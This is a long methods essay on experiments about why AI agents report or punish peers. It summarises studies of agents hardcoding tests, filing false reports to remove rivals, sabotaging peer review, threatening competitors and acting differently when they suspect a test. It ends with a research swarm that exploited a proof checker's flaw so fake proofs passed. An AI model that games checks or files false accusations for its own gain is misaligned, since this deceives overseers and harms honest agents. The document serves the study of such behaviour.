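A silent peer, which appeared in the list of team members but never posted, served as a control to separate the effect of a cheating peer's message from the effect of having a fourth member. With the silent peer, 62.9% of agents cheated, compared with 66.2% after the cheating message and 55.7% after the honest one. Both messages broke the ban on discussing tasks, so the difference in cheating rates between them must come from what the peer had done about its test.

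Punishment experiments need the same kind of baseline, a target that is present but has done nothing wrong. Ozer and colleagues counted reports only in teams with a cheating peer, so we don't know how many agents would have reported an honest peer for discussing its task. That number would have been useful because the instructions explicitly banned discussion, but they never mentioned hardcoding and only required agents to follow the specification. An agent that reported only the hardcoding might be enforcing what the instructions implied, or it might just dislike cheating.

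### Missing the violation

An enforcer that doesn't act on a violation may be tolerant, or it may not have seen the violation. In the same experiment, none of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the peer's message, because they submitted their work as soon as their tests passed. Their reports are therefore not evidence of how they would treat an agent that cheats.

The Claude models could easily have been in the same position. In the first pilot, 36 agents from the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol had already decided to submit when they were notified of a new message, and none read it. The researchers then made the notice appear earlier, and in the main experiment more than 90% of Claude agents read the message. With the original timing, the two Claude models would have seemed indifferent to cheating, even though they reported it most often.

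In the main experiment, 332 of the 420 agents with a cheating peer read its message. Assuming only those agents could report the cheating, excluding the rest raises the reporting rate from 30% to about 38%. But agents that check the chat may differ from those that don't, so excluding the rest can introduce a new bias. It is safer to put the violation in the enforcer's prompt, then ask a copy of the enforcer what the target did.

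### Training stage

Even a well-controlled result may hold for only one version of a model. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams whose members all received the same reward. They saved checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) and ran each one 30 times in each of three scenarios. In the first, the agents could take control from a human committee or raise concerns with an inspector. In the second, they could sign a doctored safety report or alert the regulator. In the third, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, which they could report to an evaluations team.

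| Reported to humans | Step 50 | Steps 165–170 | Step 190 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover (share of runs) | 100% | at most 7% | at most 7% | at most 7% |
| Doctored safety report (share of engineers) | 68% | 36–38% | 68% | 53% |
| Cyberattack (share of runs) | 77% | 0–3% | 0% | 0% |

The model's engineers usually kept quiet about a doctored report at step 170 but usually spoke up at step 190, so testing only one of these checkpoints would be misleading. At every checkpoint, at least 99% of the engineers refused to sign the report. The model's own compliance stayed stable while its willingness to report others changed, so an experimenter can't infer one from the other.

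The agents still noticed the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97% to 100% of runs up to step 180, although by then almost none actually alerted it. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they did not test this. From step 186, a different version of the model controlled the agents that applied the pressure, so the last two figures for the cyberattack are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

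If an experimenter measures an enforcer's preferences on one version from training and its punishments on another, differences between the versions can look like evidence of either a norm or a preference. Both measurements should use the same version, and the experiment should be repeated on at least one other. A measure near its ceiling can also hide changes between versions. In a public goods game, the Avalon model's contributions fell from 81% of its tokens at step 100 to 31% at step 150, but when the game included a punishment stage, they stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

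### Instructions, famous games and tests

Ye and Steinhardt's prompts remind agents to report, and many other prompts also contain instructions that could produce the behaviour under study. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations with language-model agents and had six frontier models read the instructions. The models classified 50.6% of the prompts as steering agents toward a particular result. That figure is rough, because the models agreed only moderately with human readers, but steering can change results. One study of fake news told its agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news at the end fell from 56% to 33%.

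To separate obedience from norm enforcement, an experimenter can write four versions of the prompt, varying whether it includes the rule and whether it includes a request to report. The experimenter can then check whether agents still report forbidden acts without the request.

A model can also work out what the experimenter expects. When *The PIMMUR Principles* asked the six models to infer each simulation's purpose from its instructions, they were right 65.2% of the time overall, about 91% for public goods and common-resource games, and about 95% for bargaining games. A model that recognises a game may repeat the game's published result, as some models may have done in Bin Tareaf's altered ultimatum game.

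The audit also repeated a study of whether agents' friendships follow the theory that the enemy of an enemy is a friend. When the agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading them in a list, the share of outcomes that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. Letting the agents interact made little difference by itself, so most of the drop seems to come from hiding the theory. For the same reason, it is better to test punishment with a shared calendar than with a public goods game, because the calendar hides the theory being tested more effectively.

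Disguising the game may not be enough if the model still suspects a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this suspicion can bias behaviour in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is evaluating it, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In the second case, it may fine a target freely because it believes the fine hurts nobody.

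It is unclear how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. *SayDo* (2026) had models control simulated robots and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, compared with 39% of the others. But suspicion was not randomly assigned, so the episodes that looked most like tests may also have been the easiest to handle safely. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), inserting or removing remarks about being tested changed the rate of covert actions in one study, but had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models in another.

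Throwing out every trial in which the enforcer mentions a test is therefore a poor solution, because it removes an unrepresentative set of trials and keeps those in which the enforcer recognised the test without mentioning it. A better check is to tell some enforcers that the researchers expect them to be strict and others that the researchers expect them to be lenient. If the effect of the rule hardly changes, guesses about the study's purpose probably don't explain it.

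### Leniency toward the same model or group

Suppose a Claude enforcer reviews calendar entries from Claude agents and GPT agents, and the GPT agents write most of the day-first dates. If the enforcer is more lenient toward copies of itself, it will seem to dislike day-first dates.

Enforcers may well treat copies of themselves differently. Betley and colleagues found that Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled as Claude's, and in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they thought they were at the time. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues studied groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families. In one game, the agents voted repeatedly on which member to exclude, although no agent had broken a rule or gained from keeping its own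 model family in the group.

When agents could see each other's model family, they tended to adopt the votes of peers with the same label. The researchers scored how closely the voting blocs matched the labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The score was between 0.55 and 0.76 with true labels and at most 0.08 with no labels. It was almost as high, 0.55 to 0.69, when the researchers shuffled the labels so that each agent had the wrong family name. Blocs also formed when colours replaced the family names. The agents were evidently responding to the labels rather than to similarities in how their peers wrote.

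This study measured whose votes agents copied, so it is only indirect evidence that they are lenient toward their own family. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested leniency more directly. Agents in arbitrary groups such as "Blue" and "Gold" shared points for ten rounds and then learned that a member of one group had cheated. Several of the smaller and older OpenAI models gave a cheat from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more, out of 10, than a cheat from the other group. But on 14 of 15 OpenAI models, nearly all agents also gave up a point to publicly disavow the cheat in their own group.

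When the other group members excused the cheat, the share of agents who paid fell to 44% for GPT-4.1, 42% for GPT-4o and 8% for o3. A norm enforcer would be less likely to pay if it took the excuse to mean that the group permits such cheating, but so would an agent that cares what the others think of it. Favouritism also depended on what agents had seen. After a scripted history in which their own group favoured the other side, all 15 models favoured the other side too. Leniency toward one's own group can therefore be a learned norm, so enforcers should have either no history or the same one.

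The simplest control is to hide model names and group labels. To measure favouritism, the experimenter should instead assign the target's label at random, so that it varies independently of the rule and the act. Renaming a familiar target also helps, because an agent may be responding to what a particular individual did earlier. Chen also shows why the enforcer should have to give something up when it makes its choice. For GPT-4.1 mini, group labels alone added 6.2 points of favouritism when giving points away took nothing from the agent, but only 1.8 when the agent could keep them.

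An enforcer could also spare a copy of itself out of self-interest. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling agents how similarly they reason can lead them to cooperate. An agent that expects its copy to decide as it does may hold back, hoping the copy will too. This motive disappears if the target cannot punish the enforcer.

### Bias in the grader

Researchers often use another language model as a grader because ordinary software can check whether a date breaks a formatting rule but can't reliably check whether a post is deceptive or a report accuses someone of cheating. If the grader shares the enforcer's preferences, it may label what they both dislike a violation even when the rule allows it, and the enforcer's preference will then look like accurate enforcement.

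A grader that is too lenient causes the opposite error. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulation, a small model decided which agents had broken the rules, and any report against an agent it had not flagged counted as false. A more capable judge agreed with the small model on 81% to 89% of agents and found that it missed violations more often than it wrongly flagged them. Accurate reports of those missed violations would count as false, so a careful enforcer could seem to be reporting agents for reasons of its own.

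Ozer and colleagues had two models from different companies grade every text without telling them which model had written it or under which condition. A researcher, also unaware of both, settled the disagreements, and another independently coded a fifth of the sample. The graders agreed on 95.4% of judgments about whether a report accused the peer, and on 93.0% of judgments about whether an agent had excused its own cheating as normal.

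High agreement can be misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose each grader marks 8% of texts as containing an excuse. Two graders who did this at random would still agree 0.08² + 0.92² = 85.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

(0.93 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.52.

That is also the kappa the study reports for excuses, and it is modest. For accusations against the peer, kappa was 0.89.

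The rule for handling disagreements between graders also matters. When the researcher settled them, the reporting rates were 31.0% with an auditor and 29.0% without (p = 0.053). When only accusations marked by both graders counted, the rates were 29.0% and 25.7% (p = 0.027). Neither result passed the study's stricter threshold for multiple tests, but in a study with a single hypothesis and the usual threshold of 0.05, the choice of rule would have decided whether the effect was significant.

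### Stated reasons

Reading the enforcer's explanation can't replace these controls. *M3-BENCH* (2026), for example, has a grader score "punishment intent" from 0 to 1 according to how explicitly an agent's rationale expresses it. An agent that punishes without comment scores zero, so the score measures what agents write about punishment more than why they punish.

Agents often act differently from what they say. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models correctly ranked two options when asked separately, and changed the ranking as the risk to the group changed, but kept contributing the same amount. In one of Chen's experiments, another group mistreated the agents' own group. No GPT-4.1 agents said they would leave their group, but all of them gave up 3 of their 10 points to join a different one when they could.

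A change in behaviour may not show up in the expected words, either. In a game where Avalon agents could cooperate for a larger payoff or take a smaller guaranteed one, the share that cooperated fell from 98% to 56% over training. The agents mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, so their reasoning gave some evidence of the change. But they did not mention self-interest more often, so a grader searching for selfish motives would have missed it.

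An agent can also pick up its explanation from a peer. Of the agents that cheated in the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, 13.7% called cheating normal when a cheating peer had sent a message, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. Several cited a "team norm", although only one teammate had described cheating. When an enforcer writes that it is upholding a norm, the experimenter should treat this claim as a prediction and test it by reversing the rule.

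### A checklist for preregistration

To preregister an experiment is to publish its hypotheses, design and analysis before collecting the data. Ozer and colleagues did this before even their pilot, then listed every later change. For an experiment on why agents punish, the registration should state:

- the effects of the rule and of the preference that each hypothesis predicts, and how small an effect would count as none;
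- the full text of every prompt, including all names for the sanction and the order of the options;
- the exact version of each model and its settings;
- how the experimenter will assign rules, audiences and target labels at random;
- what the baseline target does, and how often enforcers may punish it before the results become unusable;
- which questions copies of the enforcer will answer about the rule, the violation and the purpose of the study, and what happens to the data if they answer wrongly;
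- how the analysis will treat unreadable answers;
- who or what will grade the text, what the graders will not know, and how to settle disagreements;
- whether the unit of analysis is a decision, an agent or a whole team, and how to correct for multiple tests.

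## Test reporting and removal where rivals gain from each other's loss

The calendar experiment was designed so that the enforcer has nothing to gain. This is seldom possible on real platforms, because the agents best placed to notice a violation often compete with the agent that committed it. Ye and Steinhardt simulated three environments with competing agents, half of which were likely to break the rules. They wanted to design a reporting system that dishonest agents can't exploit, but their results are also relevant to motive, because agents benefit more from removing a rival in some of the environments than in others.

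### Three environments

In the marketing environment described at the start, each agent sees its own votes and the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts from the previous round.

In the chatbot environment, the software pairs agents at random each round and gives both the same user request. Five simulated users vote on the answers, and the winner earns 1 point. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's policies, forbid things like harmful content and privacy violations, and require answers to be helpful and accurate.

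In the fishing environment, between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that can hold 3,000 fish. Each may take up to 100 fish per round and earns what it catches. If *P* fish are left after the harvest, the lake then gains

0.3 × *P* × (1 − *P*/3000)

new fish. If fewer than 100 are left, the fishery closes for good. Growth peaks at 225 fish per round, when 1,500 are left, so twelve agents could each take about 19 fish per round indefinitely. The rules call for sustainable fishing and honesty about catches.

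Each simulation lasts up to 15 rounds, and an agent can report any number of others in each round. Agents learn who has been removed but not who reported them, so they can't easily retaliate against a reporter or impress other agents by reporting.

Obedience is harder to rule out as a motive for reporting, since every agent's instructions include a reminder to report violations. Agents in early trials rarely reported anyone, so Ye and Steinhardt added a sentence to the chatbot instructions telling agents to think about how to improve their position on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Mentioning the two together may have suggested to the agents that reporting is a way to climb the leaderboard.

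### Misaligned and compliant agents

In the main experiments, all agents ran on versions of Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned (further trained) one version on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Ye and Steinhardt fine-tuned a second version on good advice and secure code, so that any difference between the two would come from the content of the examples rather than the extra training. In each simulation, half the agents used the first version ("misaligned") and half used the second ("compliant"). All agents received the same rules and goals.

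This comparison can't show how often a model without such training would report. After 1,000 training examples, neither version reported anyone in the marketing environment. Between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, accurate reports by compliant agents and false reports by misaligned agents both increased.

A report counted as accurate if a small model acting as judge had flagged its target. When a stronger judge checked agents the small one had cleared, it found violations by 13% of them in marketing, 28% in the chatbot environment and 37% in fishing. Some of the reports counted as false were therefore probably accurate, especially in fishing.

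### Accurate reports by misaligned agents

Ye and Steinhardt first tested a platform that removed every reported agent without checking whether the report was true. Misaligned agents broke the rules much more often than compliant ones in all three environments. In marketing and the chatbot environment, most of the misaligned agents' reports were false, and the platform removed compliant agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. But in fishing, most of the misaligned agents' reports were accurate. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with another model, GPT-OSS-120B.

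They attribute the difference to what the reporters stood to gain. A marketing agent benefits from the removal of any rival, honest or not, because every rival takes votes. In fishing, an agent that takes 100 fish a round threatens everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has a good reason to report it.

These agents made accurate reports in the fishing environment, but they often broke the rules themselves, and in the other two environments they mostly accused agents that the judge had cleared. Accurate reports are therefore weak evidence that an agent is trying to enforce a norm, particularly when the rule protects something the agent wants.

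Groups can also reach sound judgments through partly selfish votes. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), language models competed in debates that only one could win. When they voted on each other's proposals, the results mostly followed the quality of the answers. But in their comments, the agents also scapegoated opponents, deliberately rating them badly to protect themselves.

An alternative to Ye and Steinhardt's explanation of the contrast is that violations were more common in fishing, so even random reports would have been accurate more often. In the sample used to compare the two judges, the small judge flagged 55% of fishing agents and 31% of marketing agents. But it also flagged 56% of agents in the chatbot environment, where misaligned agents still filed mostly false reports. The frequency of violations might explain the difference between fishing and marketing, but not the one between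 fishing and the chatbot environment.

Violations are also easier to recognise in fishing than in marketing, because every agent sees how many fish the others took, and it is easier to tell that a catch of 100 is excessive than that a product claim is deceptive. Compliant agents filed few false reports in marketing, so the task wasn't too hard for the model. But training on bad advice and insecure code may have made the misaligned version careless, in which case it would file false reports without any plan to eliminate rivals.

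The strategic explanation also has a gap, because the gain from removing a rival explains why misaligned agents reported overfishing but not why they mostly spared the agents that fished responsibly. If twelve agents each take 19 fish and the platform removes one, the others can take about 20 each. Removing an agent that takes 100 frees about five times as many fish, but agents gave up nothing by reporting and the platform acted on every report, so an agent that wanted only fish should have reported everyone. In the chatbot environment, by contrast, removing an average rival brings little gain, because the software will pair the reporter with someone else anyway.

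### Prompted agents and the size of the gain

In other simulations, Ye and Steinhardt created bad agents with prompts instead of training. One prompt told agents to win at any cost but did not mention reporting. A second hinted that they could eliminate competitors through the platform's enforcement system, and a third told them outright to file reports for this purpose.

In marketing and the chatbot environment, the first prompt increased false reports only modestly. Agents needed at least the hint to make nearly as many false reports as the fine-tuned agents. In fishing, even the first prompt led to far more false reports than fine-tuning did, and the agents reported each other so indiscriminately that most had been removed within three rounds. These agents could see every catch too, so good visibility isn't enough to make reports accurate.

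The prompted agents used a version of Qwen3-Next that reasons at length before answering and the fine-tuned agents did not, which confounds the comparison between them. The compliant agents in these simulations were prompted to identify and report violations, so they may have reported accurately only because they were following instructions.

Misaligned agents filed false reports at about the same rate with 16, 32 or 64 marketing agents, though agents that report in order to gain might be expected to report more in smaller groups, where each removal helps the remaining agents more. If all 64 users vote and the votes are spread evenly, removing one of 16 agents raises the average from 4 votes per agent to 4.27. Removing one of 64 raises it from 1 to 1.02, a gain about 17 times smaller. Showing agents more or fewer of the top posts made no clear difference either.

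Gain may still have mattered despite this null result. In the formula given earlier, an agent sanctions when its combined motives outweigh the cost *c*. Here *c* was zero, so any gain would be enough. Ye and Steinhardt also suggest that the models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the number of competitors. If removals lasted only one round, charging a tenth of a vote for each report would help distinguish these explanations, because a false report would produce a net gain with 16 agents but not with 64. For permanent removals, the experimenter would have to base the charge on the gain over all remaining rounds.

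Agents that stand to gain from a removal don't always support it. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had five agents share a fishery and vote on laws they wrote as short programs. In the harshest version, the lake could not feed all five, so removing one would have helped the rest. Agents often proposed laws that would remove one of them, but across all versions of the game, only 1.6% of these laws passed when the ballot named the agent to be removed. These removals were mainly a way to save food, and agents may be more willing to remove someone they can accuse of breaking a rule.

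### Evidence from written reasoning

Ye and Steinhardt also had a model read 896 transcripts from the marketing environment. It labelled a transcript "explicit abuse" if the agent had connected at least one report to harming a competitor or gaining an advantage. Transcripts from misaligned agents received this label much more often than those from compliant ones. One misaligned agent planned to report an agent with a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

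Ye and Steinhardt treat the number of such transcripts as a minimum, because agents can report for strategic reasons without writing them down. But the label can also overstate the role of gain, because it applies even when an agent cites a real violation and mentions the competitive benefit only as a side effect. That agent might have filed the same report against a non-competitor. Training on bad advice may also have made the misaligned agents more willing to state a selfish reason, whether or not it motivated them.

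An agent's written reasoning is more useful when read alongside its reports. If the agent accuses a rival that followed the rules and writes that it wants less competition, both the accusation and the remark suggest it acted for its own gain. If the report is accurate, we can't tell from the same remark whether the agent would have reported the violation anyway.

### Five ways to handle reports

Because misaligned agents could remove rivals so easily, Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms for acting on reports:

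- **Naive** removes every reported agent.
- **Checked** has a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, verify each report, and removes the target only if the verifier finds a clear violation.
- **Backfire** does the same but also removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report.
- **RepVote** gives each reporter a reputation and uses it to decide which reports to verify.
- **EscRepVote** works like RepVote but lowers a reporter's reputation further with each additional false report.

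Under RepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has the reputation

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent therefore starts with a reputation of 2/3. When it reports another agent, the target's suspicion score rises by the reporter's reputation. Once that score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines the target, the reporters' reputations change according to the result, and the score returns to zero. A new agent can trigger a check alone, while agents with lower reputations need others to report the target too or must report it repeatedly themselves.

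An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing false reports with accurate ones. As long as fewer than a third of its reports are false, its reputation will eventually settle above 2/3. EscRepVote prevents this by counting the first false report as *k*, the second as 2*k*, the third as 3*k* and so on. The reputation becomes

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k* × *f*(*f* + 1)/2).

Ye and Steinhardt set the penalty factor *k* to 3. The table shows the reputation of an agent that has filed only false reports, and how many accurate reports it would then need to bring its reputation back to 2/3.

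| False reports | RepVote: reputation | RepVote: accurate reports needed | EscRepVote: reputation | EscRepVote: accurate reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Out of 300 reports, an agent could make 100 false ones under RepVote without ending below 2/3, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

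EscRepVote also heavily penalizes honest agents that make mistakes. Suppose a careful agent files 300 reports and the verifier rejects 15 of them. Its reputation is 0.95 under RepVote but 0.44 under EscRepVote, well below a newcomer's. Agents in a 15-round simulation may never file enough reports for this to matter, but a platform that runs for months would probably need to stop counting old mistakes.

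To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt counted the rule-breaking and rule-abiding agents each one removed. Their summary score equals 1 if removals are random and is higher if the mechanism mostly removes rule-breakers. They used twelve settings, since each of the three environments had four kinds of bad agents, one fine-tuned and three prompted.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Lowest score in the twelve settings |
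|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 (chatbot, told to abuse reports) |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 (fishing, told to abuse reports) |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 (chatbot, fine-tuned) |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 (fishing, told to win at any cost) |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 (fishing, given a hint) |

Naive fails when agents file many false reports. Checked stops many of these, but a dishonest agent can keep trying without penalty. Backfire had the highest scores when prompts encouraged abuse, including 6.83 in the chatbot environment, because agents that file many false reports soon get themselves removed. With fine-tuned chatbot agents, Backfire did worse than random removal, probably because it also removes honest agents after a single mistake by them or by the verifier.

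RepVote did best in fishing with fine-tuned agents but poorly against prompted ones. EscRepVote was first or second in eleven of the twelve settings and never performed close to random. It also needed less work from the verifier than Checked did in eight settings.

Small differences between these scores may be due to chance. Ye and Steinhardt varied the penalty factor, using four runs per setting instead of eight. In one chatbot setting, the score rose from 3.13 to 6.61 as the factor went from 3 to 5, then fell to 3.64 at a factor of 7. They attribute such jumps to variation between runs.

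The mechanisms also probably didn't deter anyone. The reporting instructions included a warning that the target might be banned, but nothing about reputations or penalties for false reports. The improvement probably came from removing or ignoring unreliable reporters. If a platform announced the penalties, agents seeking gain might file fewer false reports, and would then look more like norm enforcers.

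*Breaking the Secret* (2026) relies on deterrence instead. It proposes that an agent pay a deposit to report collusion, which it loses if the report is rejected, and receive a reward if the report is confirmed. If *q* is the chance of confirmation, *R* the reward, *G* the gain from the target's removal and *D* the deposit, reporting pays when

*q* × (*R* + *G*) > (1 − *q*) × *D*.

If the verifier has a 5% chance of confirming a false report, filing one would be profitable only if the reward and gain together were more than 19 times the deposit. This should discourage agents that care about money. It might not stop an agent that wants revenge, since people in the experiments described earlier paid to punish even when they got nothing back.

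### When accurate sanctions are enough

A good mechanism can make removals more accurate whatever the reporters' motives. If the rules are stable, the verifier is reliable and the platform's owner only wants deceptive posts gone, it hardly matters that someone reported the vitamin seller to win its customers. Competition may even help, because rivals have a reason to look for violations that nobody else would bother to report.

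A verifier can reject false reports, but it can't examine violations that nobody reports. An agent that wants votes may report deceptive posts by popular rivals and ignore equally deceptive ones by agents with no audience. Every removal would then be accurate, yet unpopular agents could break the rules freely. The platform could partly correct this by checking some agents at random.

How a reporter responds to a rule change depends on what kind of preference it has. An agent that reports what it dislikes may ignore a new rule, such as a duty to disclose sponsors. If the verifier is reliable, an agent seeking gain will probably report rivals that break the new rule, because doing so can get them removed. Selfish reporters can then adapt to new rules better than reporters with strong principles of their own.

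A weak verifier reverses this advantage. Suppose it wrongly confirms 5% of false reports, each time independently. Under Checked, an agent that reports the same innocent rival in all 15 rounds has a 54% chance of getting it removed:

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54.

Under EscRepVote, an agent's first report triggers a check. If the check doesn't confirm the report, the reporting agent's reputation drops so low that it needs two more reports to trigger another check, then four, then seven. If no other agent reports the target, the target faces four checks in 14 rounds, and its chance of removal falls to about 19%. But if the verifier consistently misreads a particular kind of post, reputations won't protect the target, because the first report will be enough to remove it.

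Verifiers this small may well make systematic errors. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found biases in every judge model it tested. On one benchmark, listing the scoring scale in descending order changed 46% of Qwen3-8B's scores. That model is about 13 times the size of Ye and Steinhardt's verifier. Their verifier also reads the reporter's stated reason, so a convincing false accusation might sway it.

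An agent's motive also affects what it does outside the reporting system, which a mechanism that only checks reports would miss. Some of Ye and Steinhardt's misaligned agents threatened competitors in private messages, asked others to report a rival, or sent an opponent misleading advice about how to answer a user.

### A reporter that gains nothing

To find out how much the gain matters, an experimenter needs to eliminate the gain and keep everything else the same. Ye and Steinhardt did not include such a condition. Their three environments differ in what agents gain from a removal, but also in their rules, what agents can see and how easy it is to recognise a violation.

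The closest existing test is in *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a scientific conference where 50 language-model agents reviewed each other's papers while competing for acceptance. A reviewer could score a rival's paper lower than it deserved, which resembles a false report. Ten of the agents were split into two alliances of five and told to maximise their alliance's acceptances.

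Alliance members running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lowered rivals' scores in 75% of cases, compared with 12% for other reviewers. When the researchers told members to count only their own papers, the figure fell to 39%. With Qwen3.7-Flash, the same instruction reduced it from 30% to 26%, compared with 13% to 15% for other reviewers. The shared goal therefore accounted for more than half of the extra sabotage with DeepSeek but less than a third with Qwen.

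Some of what remained may reflect loyalty to the alliance, which the instructions still mentioned. All reviewers also still gained when a rival's paper failed, because the experiment removed only the gain to their allies.

Human peer review offers a way to remove the personal gain too. *Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) describes "impartial" rules under which a reviewer's ranking of other people's work can't affect the position of their own. It also presents a test for cases without such rules, which checks whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than chance would predict. A similar test on reporting logs could check whether agents mostly report those whose removal helps them. This test would suit the chatbot environment best, because the software there assigns opponents at random.

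In the marketing environment, an experimenter could replace each removed agent with a newcomer that obeys the rules and attracts as many votes. The violation would stop, but the reporter would gain nothing. Leaving the votes with the removed agent's deceptive posts would not work, because an agent that cares about the rule would then have little reason to report them. The same replacement works for chatbots if the newcomer is as strong an opponent as the agent it replaces.

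The fishing case is harder because the rule protects what the agents want. A newcomer that fishes responsibly leaves more for everyone, and one that takes as much as the overfisher breaks the same rule. The reporter should instead be an agent with no share in the lake. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* proposes similar "shadow agents" that watch the others without competing for the main resource. But these would earn rewards for detecting collusion, which gives them another reason to report. In a test of motive, the observer should receive the same payment whether or not it reports anyone.

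The experimenter should tell the reporters about the arrangement and ask a copy of each whether a removal would benefit it. Otherwise, an agent might keep filing false reports because it assumes that fewer rivals always means more votes.

The same model should also be tested with and without the gain. Ozer and colleagues studied coding agents that had no stated gain from reporting a teammate's cheating, and found that the reporting rate depended mostly on the model. Comparing agents with nothing to gain on one model with competitors on another would therefore be weak evidence of how gain affects reporting.

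These invented numbers show how often a model might report targets that did and did not break a rule:

| | Target broke a rule | Target broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter gains from removal | 60% | 30% |
| Reporter gains nothing | 50% | 5% |

Gaining from a rival's loss raises the rate of accurate reports by 10 percentage points and the rate of false reports by 25. Most of the accurate reports would have been made without this incentive, but most of the false ones would not.

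The share of reports that are accurate would be a poor substitute for these rates, because it can make an agent look far more honest where violations are common. When the reporter gains and half of the targets break a rule, 67% of its reports are accurate. If 90% break a rule, the figure rises to 95%, even though the reporter behaves the same way.

Reports that agents still make when they gain nothing from them could come from the rule, the agent's own dislike of the act or the reminder to report. The controls described earlier can separate these causes. For example, the platform could forbid opening a post with a question in half of the simulations and require it in the other half.

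Another useful variation is to apply the rule to the reporting agent itself. In Rehm's fishery, agents wrote removal laws in general terms and learned only afterwards whom the law would remove. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own law 85% of the time when the law removed another agent and 3% of the time when the law removed the agent that wrote it. Seven of the eight models showed a gap in this direction. Being removed is a much greater loss than having a rival stay, so this doesn't show that the model wanted the other agent gone for its own benefit. A milder penalty, such as losing one round's votes, would make the two cases easier to compare.

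## Read sanctions in open-ended simulations and live platforms

Rehm could compare how a model voted on its own removal and on another agent's because the simulation put both to a vote. Many sanctions among agents happen without such a planned comparison. An agent finds that another has cheated and complains, or a group votes to expel a member, and researchers read the logs afterwards. These cases are useful because the agents decide for themselves whether and how to react, whereas in a punishment game the option to punish is built in. But the rule, the enforcer's dislikes and its gain usually all favor the same sanction, as when an agent reports the vitamin seller, so it is hard to tell which one motivated the agent.

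### How to code an episode

A coder should begin with what each act did to its target. A complaint that nobody reads is only an attempted sanction, and a warning may even help the agent that receives it. The prompts and logs should then answer five questions about each sanction or attempt:

1. Which rule had the agents received? The coder needs its exact text, its date and its author, and should check whether each agent had grounds to think that the others knew the rule and followed it.
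2. Who gained? This includes anything the target had won, used up or blocked that the enforcer wanted for itself.
3. Who could see the sanction? A private message, a public post and a complaint to the operators each have a different audience.
4. Did the enforcer also sanction similar acts by its allies, and did it commit such acts itself?
5. What did the instructions encourage? A complaint form or a checklist with a commenting step can produce sanctions by agents that don't care about the rule.

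The coder should also count the agents that saw the violation and did nothing, and separately those that never saw it.

An act is weak evidence for one explanation when the others predict it too, as the odds formula from Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan shows. Suppose an agent is 80% likely to complain about a cheater if it upholds the rule, and 70% likely if it only wants the cheater's winnings. Starting from even odds, a complaint raises the probability that it upholds the rule to 53%. Suppose the agent also turns down a safe opportunity to cheat, which is 80% likely if it upholds the rule and 20% likely if it only wants the winnings. The probability then rises to 82%.

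A language model used as the coder can mistake accurate accusations for false reports. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) had a model search the logs of simulated towns for deception. It flagged 28 acts in the town that mixed models from several companies, but the records confirmed only 12. Some of the rest were truthful reports of theft and arson that the model had labelled as fabricated.

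### The DeepMind swarm

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an unplanned episode in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library. The software added every proof that passed an automatic checker to this library. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the agents' prompts, which required proofs to be "mathematically genuine" and warned that any attempt to get around the checker would be rejected.

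After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a flaw that let fake proofs pass. Others learned the method from the library and from messages, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34.

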